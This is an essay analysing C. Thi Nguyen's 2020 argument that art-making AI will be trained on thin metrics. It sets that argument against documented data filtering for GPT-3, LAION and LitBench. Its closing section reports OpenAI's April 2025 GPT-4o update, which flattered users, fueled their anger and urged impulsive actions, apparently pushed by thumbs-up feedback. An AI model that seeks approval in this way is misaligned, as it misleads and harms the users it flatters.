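# C. Thi Nguyen's "Who Trains the Machine Artist?" (2020) on GPT-3, art and what machines are trained to aim at

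## What did Nguyen argue about GPT-3 in 2020?

"Who Trains the Machine Artist?" is an essay of about 900 words by C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher then teaching at the University of Utah. It was published on the philosophy site Daily Nous on 30 July 2020. Nguyen used GPT-3, a new text-generating program from OpenAI, as his example. He argued that if large institutions set out to make art with such systems, they would train them on whatever is easy to measure, such as clicks and hours watched, and so miss most of what makes art valuable.

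GPT-3 is a language model. Given some text, it estimates which word is likely to come next, and it can produce whole pages by repeating that step. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learned from a filtered crawl of the web, a smaller set of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. People were surprised that the finished model could attempt tasks it had not been specially trained for, given an instruction and a handful of examples. In June, OpenAI (2020) let outside developers apply for access, and in July *MIT Technology Review* published a report titled *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely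 mindless*.

Nguyen's essay was one of nine in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues (2020), a group post on Daily Nous that Annette Zimmermann guest-edited. The site's editor later recalled that most of its readers had not heard of GPT-3 at the time. Zimmermann told readers to expect brief thoughts put together at very short notice, not position papers. Some of the gaps in Nguyen's argument are to be expected in such a short essay.

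### The argument in steps

Nguyen's argument runs as follows.

1. AI may make art. Nguyen has no objection in principle, and he grants that GPT-3 already shows promise with literary text and with games. He worries about the targets at which companies will probably aim such systems "in this socio-economic reality".

2. The trouble goes beyond bias. A biased model has picked up a skewed picture of the world from its data. Nguyen fears "a systematic mismatch between the training targets and what's actually valuable about art". A training target is whatever standard decides which examples, outputs or products count as good, and a company could clean every prejudice out of its data and still have the wrong standard.

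3. Netflix already works this way with human-made art. On Nguyen's telling, the company produced the series *House of Cards* because it matched what the viewing data said customers wanted. The measures behind those data seem to be very simple ones, such as how many hours a customer watches and how quickly customers binge a series.

4. Art can do much more than hold an audience. Nguyen's example comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum: narratives can acquaint us with emotional perspectives other than our own and refine our moral sensitivities.

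5. Perhaps the people at Netflix confuse binge-watching with artistic worth, and perhaps they do not. It makes no difference, because they have no easy way to measure the subtler things and can only optimize for what they can measure.

6. Large institutions in general have this limitation. Nguyen takes the point from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. A big bureaucracy can manage only what fits its standard categories and quantities, which Scott calls legible, and qualities that vary from place to place or person to person do not fit.

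7. Machine learning adds a demand of its own, for vast amounts of easily gathered data. Anyone who wants a version of GPT-3 that makes good art, and does not just regurgitate the internet, has to sort good examples from bad on a mass scale. That takes a cheap method of evaluation. Nguyen suggests photos with many upvotes, or the YouTube videos with the highest view counts or search rankings.

8. The standard will therefore probably be a thin measure, meaning a simple, countable stand-in for a richer value.

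9. Games are the most worrying case. Many makers, players and critics already treat a game as good if it is addictive, although games can also sculpt beautiful actions, explore political and economic systems, or make room for free play. Addictiveness is the easy one to measure.

10. So GPT-3, powerful as it is, "will tend to be aimed at overly simple targets".

Step 5 is more important than its length suggests, because it implies that hiring executives with better taste wouldn't solve the problem Nguyen describes. Critics of commercial culture often blame executives' poor taste. But even a company full of people who love film would have to choose among thousands of projects using information it can collect, compare and pass up the hierarchy, and love of film is hard to record in that form.

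### How much the borrowed ideas support

Nussbaum's own claim is narrower than the one Nguyen takes from her. In *Literature and Ethical Theory* (2003), Nussbaum defends the moral value of "certain works of literature", above all the novels of Henry James, and says in a note that she tries to avoid global claims about literature or even about novels. Her main example is *The Golden Bowl*, whose heroine, Maggie Verver, has no set rules for judging what matters in the people around her. She must work it out by paying close attention and, now and then, by mercifully choosing not to look. A reader who follows her does the same kind of work, which Nussbaum considers moral activity in itself and not just a depiction of it.

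This value is hard to count because it lies in what a reader does while reading. Two people can spend the same ten hours on the novel with only one of them doing it, and no one could tell them apart from a log of hours. Nussbaum also offers an idea that Nguyen could have used but didn't. In the Aristotelian ethics she favors, several different things have ultimate value, and no single quantity can measure them all. If that is right, a single engagement score would misrepresent the value of art even if a company could measure engagement perfectly. The view is contested, however, and Nussbaum concedes that James would give a committed utilitarian no reason to accept it.

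Scott's standard example of legibility is a forest. States that wanted timber came to see only the timber, and overlooked the food, medicines, shelter and clothing that people also got from the woods. Nguyen applies the idea to companies, and says that Scott counts corporations among his "states". That is a little hasty, but Scott did move in that direction. According to a summary by the editors of Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate, he ended an essay by warning that large actors in a market will often see like a state too. In a reply there, Donald Boudreaux raised an objection that Nguyen leaves out. He argued that people benefit from standardized information because it lets strangers collaborate over long distances and so spreads ideas. The view count can be defended in a similar way. It is a crude measure of a film, but it can bring an unknown director to the attention of people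 who share no critics, language or friends with her.

Nguyen's most concrete case is the gambling industry. He mentions a "whole science" of addictive design and its term "time-on-device". Natasha Dow Schüll documents the term's use in *Addiction by Design*, her study of machine gambling in Las Vegas. At a trade panel she heard industry representatives speak of gamblers' desire for time-on-device, and a developer praised newer machines because players "can really get into that zone". One gambler, Mollie, had spent entire paychecks in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance. She told Schüll that she played to keep playing, not to win.

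The example is useful to Nguyen because it shows harm without any error in measurement. The machines hold Mollie for hours, which is what she says she wants and what the industry wants, but the result is still bad for her. In 2003 the head of the industry's main lobby put the machines' share of profits at over 85 percent. How far this applies to other games is less clear, and presumably depends on how they make money. A slot machine earns more the longer someone plays, whereas a game sold once for a fixed price does not. Nguyen says that "a significant portion" of the games industry is in the grip of addictiveness, but he gives no figures.

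### Three places where a target can enter

A company that builds an art-making system decides what counts as good at three points at least: when it chooses the training data, when it rewards the model's outputs, and when it judges the finished product. Nguyen writes as though the company set all its training targets at once, but his examples come from different points, and the pressure toward thin measures is stronger at some than at others.

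Training on upvoted photos or the most-viewed videos is a way of choosing the data. Nguyen is right that nobody can hand-pick the data for pretraining. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and no staff of editors could read that much. But a company can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, but they wrote that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. People could choose a few thousand stories by hand, as they do when they edit a large anthology. In June 2020, OpenAI was already offering developers the option of fine-tuning on a data set of their own, "small or large".

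When training rewards outputs instead, the model produces some text, people or a program score it, and further training pushes the model toward whatever scored well. Nguyen gives no example of this, though the same OpenAI announcement mentioned learning from human feedback, which users or hired labelers would provide. Brown and colleagues wrote that their pretraining objective "weights every token equally" and doesn't distinguish what is more important to predict from what is less important. They named learning the objective from humans as a promising direction. Human feedback can be a poet's marginal notes or a thumbs-up from someone in a hurry, so whether it makes the target richer or thinner depends on who gives it and how long they spend.

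The Netflix story concerns how a product is judged. People, not a model, wrote and filmed *House of Cards*, and in Nguyen's account Netflix decided to make it partly on the basis of viewing data. The story is therefore evidence about how a company commissions work, but it offers little evidence about what a model would learn. A company can train a model by one standard and judge its output by another. For example, it could train a model on the best literature it can find and then keep only those features that lengthen a user's session. It could also train on upvotes and leave the final choice to a demanding editor.

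GPT-3 itself fits the argument rather loosely. It was pretrained to predict the next word, which a model can do for a great novel or an advertisement without any standard of which is better. Clicks and hours watched had no direct part in that objective. Nguyen's worry is really about what he calls GPT-3's children, which somebody would have to deliberately train to make art.

### From "likely" to "by its very nature"

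For most of the essay, Nguyen predicts what companies will do, given what is profitable under present economic conditions. He says data sets are "most likely to be built around simple, easy-to-capture targets". His last sentence makes a broader claim about the technology itself, that GPT-3 will tend toward overly simple targets "by its very nature". That claim would apply to a public library or an arts council as much as to Netflix.

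The forecast does not entail the stronger claim. Nguyen argues that a model like GPT-3 needs a great deal of data, so the method of sorting it must be cheap. To reach "by its very nature", he also needs the premise that any standard cheap enough to use on such a model, at whatever stage, is too thin to track what is valuable in art. He treats this premise as obvious, and it may be true, but being cheap does not by itself make a standard too thin.

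Some data that a trainer can easily copy still reflects slow and careful judgment, such as anthologies, prize lists and university syllabuses. These lists have blind spots, since committees have fashions and syllabuses are conservative, but they are not click counts. In OpenAI's own paper, Brown and colleagues listed critiquing a short story among the tasks for which a large set of labeled examples is hard to collect. They wanted partly to see whether a model could do such tasks from a few examples or none. If a model could become a decent critic this way, a trainer could get judgments on a mass scale without relying on view counts. In 2020 nobody had shown that GPT-3 was such a critic, but it remained possible that a model could become one, and the stronger claim requires ruling that out.

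None of this weakens the forecast much. The fact that a company could use a richer standard doesn't mean it will, particularly if the thin one brings in more money. The forecast can be checked against what companies went on to do. A few exceptions need not refute the stronger claim, since Nguyen softens it with "tend", but a cheap standard that tracked artistic value reasonably well would seriously weaken it.

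### The other eight essays

Four of the other eight contributors to the symposium asked what GPT-3 is. David Chalmers saw hints of general intelligence in it, and a possible "mindless path" to more. Shannon Vallor denied that it understands anything, because she saw understanding as a lifelong labor rather than a single clever performance. Carlos Montemayor thought it was far from genuine communication, which he believed depends on shared attention and trust. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, explained how the model picks up a task from its input and invited philosophers to predict what it would fail at.

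Others wrote about GPT-3's effects. Regina Rini imagined an internet where nobody can tell people from bots or cares much about the difference. Henry Shevlin expected users to grow attached to such systems. He had himself felt obliged to comfort a GPT-3 imitation of the novelist Terry Pratchett. Justin Khoo argued on free-speech grounds that bot speech should be regulated.

Zimmermann's argument is the closest to Nguyen's. She writes about injustice, and points out that anyone who builds a system to score criminals as "high risk" must first decide what the label means and how to measure it. Like Nguyen, she is worried about the standard behind a system, but she discusses courts and language, not art. Only Nguyen focuses on who sets the target for art. His argument does not depend on how the dispute over understanding is resolved, because a machine with a rich inner life would worry him just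 as much if it were trained to maximize viewing hours.

The essay drew little response at the time. In *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, her summary of the symposium for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Zimmermann quoted Chalmers, Vallor, Rini and Khoo but mentioned Nguyen only in the list of contributors. None of the 18 comments on the symposium's archived page addresses his argument. The commenters mostly discussed consciousness, how the model works, and whether students would use it to write essays.

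## How does the essay fit with Nguyen's other work?

In *We’re All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), a Science Friday radio interview, Nguyen described a conference he had attended six or seven years earlier. He was the only philosopher of art there, among machine-learning experts building what he called the first generation of art-making AIs. When he asked how they defined good art, they said they were using Netflix's data on engagement hours, the time people spend watching. He objected that this would optimize for addiction. They replied that if he showed them a large database with a better measure, they would use it. He told them he didn't think there was going to be one.

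Nguyen had already used this exchange to open *The Limits of Data*, his 2024 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. The two accounts match, except that in the 2024 version he questions a single researcher, asks specifically about the training data, and says more mildly that a system built this way might be optimizing for addictiveness more than anything else.

He dates the conference to about 2019 or 2020, around the time of the Daily Nous essay. He doesn't mention it in that essay, and he doesn't say in either telling that the essay came out of it. The story supports his argument better than *House of Cards* does, because the people building the machine had chosen the thin measure as its standard. They offered to replace it, so they don't seem to have been attached to it, which fits his view that better taste would not solve the problem. Still, the story rests on his memory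 of one conversation, and he doesn't name the researchers or say what their system went on to make.

### What points are for in a game

Nguyen's first book, *Games: Agency as Art*, came out in 2020, the same year as the essay, and helps explain why he found games the most worrying case. In Nguyen's summary, games are an art form whose medium is agency, and a designer creates both a world and who we are in it. Agency here means roughly what a person wants and what they can do about it.

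Nguyen explained the idea at more length in Yascha Mounk's interview *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*. The German board game designer Reiner Knizia says the scoring system is his most important tool because it sets the players' desires. People who have never cared about sheep want them once they read the rules. Designers also set players' abilities. Nguyen told Science Friday that one character in the role-playing game Apocalypse World can't really attack anyone or make money, and can only probe other people for their vulnerabilities, so whoever plays that character has to approach everybody in a new way.

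A game player's desire to win is temporary and serves something else. Nguyen takes this point from his teacher Barbara Herman, who distinguishes a goal from a purpose. When friends play cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun. The game is no fun unless they try to win, but someone who loses every hand may still have a good evening. *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about Nguyen's 2026 book of the same name, describes the related idea of striving play, in which a player takes on the desire to win for the sake of the struggle.

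On this view, addictiveness is a poor measure of a game because it reflects only how strongly the goal pulls people in, whatever the purpose. Connor, a caller to Science Friday, had started hiking the Appalachian Trail with his younger dog after his other dog died. He set a target of 300 miles in a year, kept a spreadsheet, and became "absolutely obsessed with it". Nguyen called this the ideal story, since the score had drawn Connor further into something he loved. Mollie, the Las Vegas gambler in Schüll's study, was also obsessed, so addictiveness alone would not distinguish her case from Connor's.

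Games also score worse on this measure when players are free to drop or change them, a freedom Nguyen values. When he took up rock climbing, the difficulty ratings led him to try harder routes, and he had to pay attention to how he moved. After about five years he stopped improving and the ratings began to spoil the climbing, so he made it his new goal to climb moderate routes as elegantly as he could. A company that wanted a game to be addictive would have reason to make such a change difficult.

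This other work strengthens the 2020 essay's warning about games, which Nguyen had little room to develop. If the scoring system sets what players want, then a machine that designs games also determines what people want, at least while they play. If its makers had rewarded it for playing time, it would favor games that give players the desires they find hardest to stop pursuing.

### From machines to people

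In *Value Capture* (2024), a paper in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, Nguyen writes about what happens when a thin measure shapes a person, rather than a machine as in the 2020 essay.

Nguyen begins with a relative's vacation in Europe. Her friends John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps were more important than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they had to weigh. He writes that there was "no Artbit or Friendbit to compete".

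His definition has three conditions. First, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the agent is in a larger setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of a value. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that part of life. Someone who follows a step count for a few months and then asks whether it has made them feel better doesn't meet the third condition, because they still judge the count by their own fuller idea of health. But people can meet it without noticing. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say that she cares about truth and wisdom, but who judges each of her articles by its citations. He calls this application capture.

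It is harder to explain why value capture is bad, since people often consent to it, and many buy a Fitbit because they want the push. Nguyen objects to the kind of value that institutions offer. He accepts that real values can come from outside, since most of us get our first ones from parents, teachers or a religion. But an institution needs measures that stay stable and that it can count at scale, so anyone who adopts one unchanged gives up fitting their values to their own personality and circumstances.

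Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by *U.S. News & World Report*. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, students used to choose among schools with different missions, which made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most seemed to care directly about getting into the "best" school. Nguyen distinguishes the students from the schools, because a dean who chases the rankings may only be responding to incentives, with her own values unchanged.

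A model trained on clicks doesn't fit the definition of value capture, at least if it starts with no richer values for the clicks to displace. Its makers may not fit it either, since the researchers at the conference could have known exactly what was wrong with engagement hours and used them anyway because they had nothing better. The clearest example of value capture in the 2020 essay is the players and critics who think a game is good if it is addictive, though Nguyen doesn't use the term there.

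Nguyen connects value capture to machine learning in *The Limits of Data*. He says it brings "a new version of this problem", in which engineers build the filtered values so deeply into technology that people forget anyone filtered them. His example comes from the AI ethicists Sina Fazelpour and David Danks, who discuss algorithms trained to predict student success. Administrators set the target, typically defining success by things like graduation and drop-out rates. They could have looked at mental health or a rich social life, but no one has large data sets showing which students become wiser or more curious.

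Nguyen writes that many training procedures generate random variations on a model and pit them against each other. He is wrong about this, or at least overstates how common this method is. He is describing evolutionary search, whereas GPT-3 and most models since have learned through small, repeated corrections to a single set of parameters. His point still holds, because both methods need a target.

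The two problems are less closely connected than "a new version" suggests. John and Shelley lost sight of what they cared about, whereas a student whom an algorithm marks as likely to fail may know exactly what she wants from college and still suffer because of the score. In both cases, somebody stops noticing what the number leaves out. Nguyen thinks this gets easier with an algorithm the further its users are from the training.

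### Why the numbers come out thin

Nguyen changed his mind about what makes institutional scoring systems harmful. He told Mounk that he had long blamed their explicitness, because they spell out exactly what counts and leave no room for discretion. It took him about a year to see that games are a counterexample. Their rules are at least as explicit, and that explicitness makes it easy for players to take on a new goal. In Human Nature Odyssey's *Can Games Save The World From Bureaucracy?* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave the answer he eventually reached: "you can house rule Dungeons and Dragons, but you can't house rule GPA". Friends can rewrite a game to suit themselves, but the grade point average would no longer serve its purpose if every teacher rewrote it.

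He relies on Theodore Porter, a historian of quantification, to explain what that job is. In 2020 he had relied on Scott's idea of legibility. Porter asked why administrators keep using numbers they know are bad, and his answer concerns how knowledge moves between contexts. Nguyen illustrates it with his own grading. He writes several paragraphs on each student essay and can fit them to the student, commenting on a would-be journalist's prose or on how a future nurse might apply an ethical theory. He can also refer to their class discussions. A professor in the business school wouldn't follow these comments, and a hiring department with 5,000 of them couldn't use them. Nobody could average them either, because one teacher writes about rigor and another about originality.

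A letter grade solves both problems. Everyone knows roughly what an A means, so grades from different teachers can go into one total. But this works only because the grade leaves out nearly everything in the comments. For Porter, the number is useful to an institution because it loses that context, and a cleverer metric would not avoid the loss.

Nguyen also draws on the historian Lorraine Daston, who describes how explicit, mechanical rules have, over the last few centuries, replaced older ones that often left a good deal to judgment. The mechanical rules were first meant to save money by replacing trained specialists with cheaper workers, and they turned out only later to suit computers. Daston argues that they work well only when circumstances don't change much. That is a serious limitation in art, where a new work may succeed by departing from what earlier audiences liked.

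*The Limits of Data* also has an example from arts funding. Members of Congress worried about nepotism and corruption at the National Endowment for the Arts, which gives federal grants to artists. According to the sociologist Jennifer Lena, they imposed ticket sales as a measure that any member of the public could understand. It replaced expert judgment, because outsiders can't easily tell such judgment from favoritism. The case extends the 2020 argument beyond companies like Netflix, since the endowment was not trying to make money from audiences.

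Porter's theory partly supplies the premise that the essay's "by its very nature" claim lacked, by offering a reason why a standard that works on a mass scale would also be thin. It also places the source of the trouble in the institution rather than the machine. Nguyen told Mounk that he is asking which measures will get the attention of a large institution, not whether a very subtle science could measure some part of life. He allows in *The Limits of Data* that specialists who collect data for one another can keep more of the detail because they can rely on a shared background. A group of poets who built a data set for training a poetry model might do the same.

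Porter's argument is also harder to apply to language models. The hiring department can't use 5,000 written comments because nobody there has time to read them, but a language model can easily take in that many, and its training data can include reviews and essays as they are. Judgments must still be turned into scores when training rewards particular outputs. So Porter's argument seems stronger for that stage of training than for pretraining, the stage Nguyen mostly had in mind in 2020.

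Mounk raised a different objection on behalf of economists. Prices are a kind of metric too, he argued, but a product can survive on a small number of enthusiasts, as an expensive bakery does in Brooklyn. A book that 0.1 percent of Americans bought would be a huge success. If he is right, even a company that cares only about revenue might make art for narrow tastes. Nguyen partly agreed, but replied that plenty of people already know what is good about a croissant, whereas the designers of small role-playing games may devote their lives to brilliant work and sell a handful of five-dollar PDFs. He admitted that he had no clean explanation of the difference.

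He has also become more willing to defend metrics. He told Mounk that he used to think they were simply terrible, and he now calls a world without them a fantasy. On Human Nature Odyssey he recalled that when philosophy departments hired by gut feeling, older white men hired people like themselves. He said that counting articles in journals that review submissions anonymously opened the profession up, but that twenty years later people had learned to write whatever would get published and cited.

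That last development is an example of what he calls value collapse. Suppose some people care about good work and give up a little success for it, while others chase only the metric. The second group will score better, so if an institution promotes people by the metric, that group will end up running it and will choose successors like themselves. Nguyen draws on a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which scientists who do the least rigorous work they can publish outcompete more careful ones. The same process could explain why a studio with access to a richer standard might stop using it. Nguyen says he isn't sure the story is right, and he thinks institutions could escape this outcome by sometimes promoting people for reasons they can't put in numbers.

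### What he has said about AI since

Nguyen says fairly little about AI in these later works, and most of it is in *The Limits of Data*. The outline of a 2024 podcast interview, The Gradient's *C. Thi Nguyen*, lists about six minutes on political value choices in machine learning and four on "AGI [artificial general intelligence] millenarianism". According to 99% Invisible, he lets the students in his technology ethics class design their own grading system, and they argue about what AI in the classroom is for. He doesn't mention the 2020 essay in *The Limits of Data*, on Science Friday or on Human Nature Odyssey.

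Part of the Human Nature Odyssey interview, published in September 2026, bears on machine art, though the interview doesn't discuss AI. Nguyen describes art and games as practices that run counter to bureaucracy, in which people can love something without having to justify it to strangers. He especially admires fan fiction and Dungeons & Dragons, where small groups make things for one another and the pleasure is mostly in the making. In 2020 he worried about the quality of what a machine would produce. If much of the value of art is in making it, a machine could meet the best possible standard for finished works and still not supply that value.

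## Were later models trained on simple measures of quality?

Nguyen predicted that large institutions would train art-making systems on simple measures of quality. Developers have since described, in varying detail, how they chose their training data, which outputs they rewarded and how they decided a model was ready for release.

OpenAI had already filtered GPT-3's training data heavily when Nguyen wrote his Daily Nous essay. The essay therefore needs correcting where it describes the data as "basically, the entire Internet" and treats filtering as something a company would have to add if it wanted good art. Brown and colleagues began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of public web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the discarded share at about 98.7 percent.

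### How OpenAI filtered GPT-3's data

The filter relied on WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI had built for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they wanted only pages that people had already picked out, but that filtering the web by hand would be "exceptionally expensive". They instead used Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, and took every outside page linked in a post with at least three karma (Reddit's name for points). They thought this score suggested that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". After some cleaning, they had about eight million documents.

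For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as examples of good writing. They trained a classifier, a simple statistical program, to distinguish these texts from unfiltered Common Crawl pages by the words they contained. The classifier gave every page in the crawl a score *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 meant that the page closely resembled the examples. OpenAI then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. With the distribution OpenAI chose for these numbers, the probability of keeping a page was 1/(2 − *s*)⁹. That is 100 percent for a score of 1, about 42 percent for 0.9, under 3 percent for 0.5 and about 0.2 percent for 0. OpenAI deliberately kept a few low-scoring pages so that the model would also see text unlike the examples.

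Reddit votes affected GPT-3 in two ways. They helped define good writing for the filter, and GPT-3 also trained directly on an enlarged version of WebText. This version of WebText made up 22 percent of the training mix but only about 4 percent of the available tokens.

This is close to the practice Nguyen feared, and OpenAI adopted it for the reason he gave. Its researchers wanted human judgment, found it too expensive at that scale and used a vote count instead. But three points on Reddit is a low threshold that probably does more to keep out junk than to pick out the best. Wikipedia, at least, entered the training data without any votes.

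A filter based on resemblance can also miss good writing of an unfamiliar kind. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description, using public data sets in place of OpenAI's private ones. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was small. A doubling of local home values, for example, went with a rise of one point. Together, the school and neighborhood features explained only about 14 percent of the variation between newspapers.

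Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter with human standards of quality. It scored articles from unreliable news outlets about as highly as articles from reliable ones. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and nonfiction, and lower than fan fiction. For anyone hoping to train a machine poet, this is a mismatch between the target and the value. Popularity was only an indirect cause, since poems scored badly because their words are unlike those of news stories and encyclopedia entries. The harm to GPT-3 was probably limited, because poems could still reach it through the book collections, which didn't pass through the filter, and Brown and colleagues printed four unedited GPT-3 poems in the style of Wallace Stevens.

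Developers of later text models kept the general method. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several ways of filtering web text by training models on the results and testing them, and another simple classifier did best. Test scores are also a limited measure of writing, but they have little to do with keeping an audience's attention.

### Pictures chosen by predicted score

Image generators fit Nguyen's forecast better, because their makers did want attractive output. The best-documented case is LAION, a nonprofit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021. It collected more than five billion captioned images from the web, then tried to pick out the attractive ones.

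*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION collected people's ratings of how much they liked images, on a scale from 1 to 10, and trained a small model to predict such ratings for other images. CLIP, an OpenAI model, first turned each image into a list of numbers. The predictor multiplied each number by a weight it had learned from the ratings and added up the results. LAION then scored 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million of them had a predicted score of 5 or more, and the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, learned from that set.

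The ratings came from a narrow group of people. About 250,000 of the rated pictures were photographs from DPChallenge, a photography site, and 15,000 were logos. Another 176,000 ratings came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of AI-generated pictures. Biderman says in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that users of the image generator did the rating, and JD-P's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* provides the program that collected their scores on the chat service Discord. Thoukydidis and hlky, in *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, call the data "limited" and put the total at around 400,000 ratings, or roughly one for every 6,000 images that LAION sorted.

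Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, tested the predictor on about 330,000 images of works of art. They paid most attention to scores of 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for high quality in computer vision research. These are some of their results for WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art:

| Artist or genre | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
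|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted pleasant Paris street scenes. None of the Metropolitan Museum of Art's 13,054 images of Islamic art or 30,011 images of Greek and Roman art scored 6.5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues think the predictor may give higher scores to flat, figurative pictures than to photographs of objects, which would partly explain this. They also found that web images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people were less likely.

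The cutoff greatly affects how much art passes the filter. At 5, the cutoff used for the first Stable Diffusion, at least half of the Picassos, Warhols and Dalís would pass, and at least half of the abstract paintings would fail. The filter made such art rarer in the training data without removing it. But Taylor and colleagues report that researchers widely use the 6.5 set to fine-tune image models, and almost nothing by these three artists would pass at that level.

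A rating from 1 to 10 is a thin measure, but it differs from those Nguyen names because raters had to look at a picture and give an opinion of it, which a view count doesn't require. The ratings created a bias toward conventional prettiness, but there is no sign that this made the pictures addictive. LAION was not a large bureaucracy, and it used a thin standard because it needed to judge billions of pictures. The case therefore supports Nguyen's claim about machine learning's demand for data more than the claim about bureaucracies that he takes from Scott.

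LAION also relied on taste when it built the predictor. Schuhmann reports that some more complicated models predicted people's ratings slightly more accurately, but LAION chose the simple one because its rankings looked best "in our subjective view". LAION made this judgment only once, when choosing the model, which then sorted the pictures by itself.

It is harder to say what image companies do now. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have grown cautious about disclosing their data, and that Stability AI described the data for a 2024 model only as varied, filtered and partly synthetic. But *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes aesthetic scorers in general as widely used to filter training data, to choose the best of several generated images, and to reward a model's outputs during training. A single scorer could therefore set the target at all three stages.

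### Stories ranked by upvotes

Developers who reward a model's outputs usually start with preference data, which show which of two outputs people liked better. They train a second model, called a reward model, on these data and use its scores to train the first. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built reward models for short stories.

Their best reward model uses a standard formula. It gives the two stories in a pair the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and treats 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)) as the probability that readers prefer the first. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. The records don't include people's reasons, so a vote for a good joke has the same effect as a vote for a moving last line.

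Fein and colleagues at Stanford took their preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and others vote on them. They knew of richer standards than votes. They observe that experts with a structured rubric judge writing reliably but at great expense, and that graduate writing programs assign remarkably similar reading. They also suggest that aligning models with human creativity might amount to "curating a great reading list". But Reddit already had over a million stories with votes attached. Better taste would not have made other data easier to collect, which was also true for the Netflix executives in Nguyen's essay.

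To clean the raw votes, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later, because an earlier story has more time to collect votes. In 65 percent of the remaining pairs the more popular story was also longer, so they removed pairs until length no longer gave an advantage. That left 43,827 pairs for training. The best reward model then correctly predicted Reddit's preference in 78 percent of new pairs. Without the timing step, a smaller model did not get past 65 percent.

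Cleaning removed some errors, but the measure still reflected what one forum liked. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. They then had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 online workers to compare the reward model's highest-ranked story with its lowest-ranked one. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57 percent of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41 percent of the time, a small margin between the first and last of 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, had matched 73 percent of Reddit's preferences without special training, but it predicted the workers' choices no better than chance.

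LitBench is a university project and doesn't show that any company trained a writing model on upvotes, but researchers still use its data. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on improving reward models with human-written critiques, includes LitBench pairs in its training data. A critique can explain why one story is better, so it gives more information than a vote. But *EnGRICH* still measures results on LitBench by how often the reward model picks the story Reddit users preferred.

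### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

The clearest evidence from a large company is about conversation rather than art. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

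OpenAI says it trains such a model in two steps after pretraining. It first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it rewards the model's answers using a combination of signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

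In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also suspected other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons.

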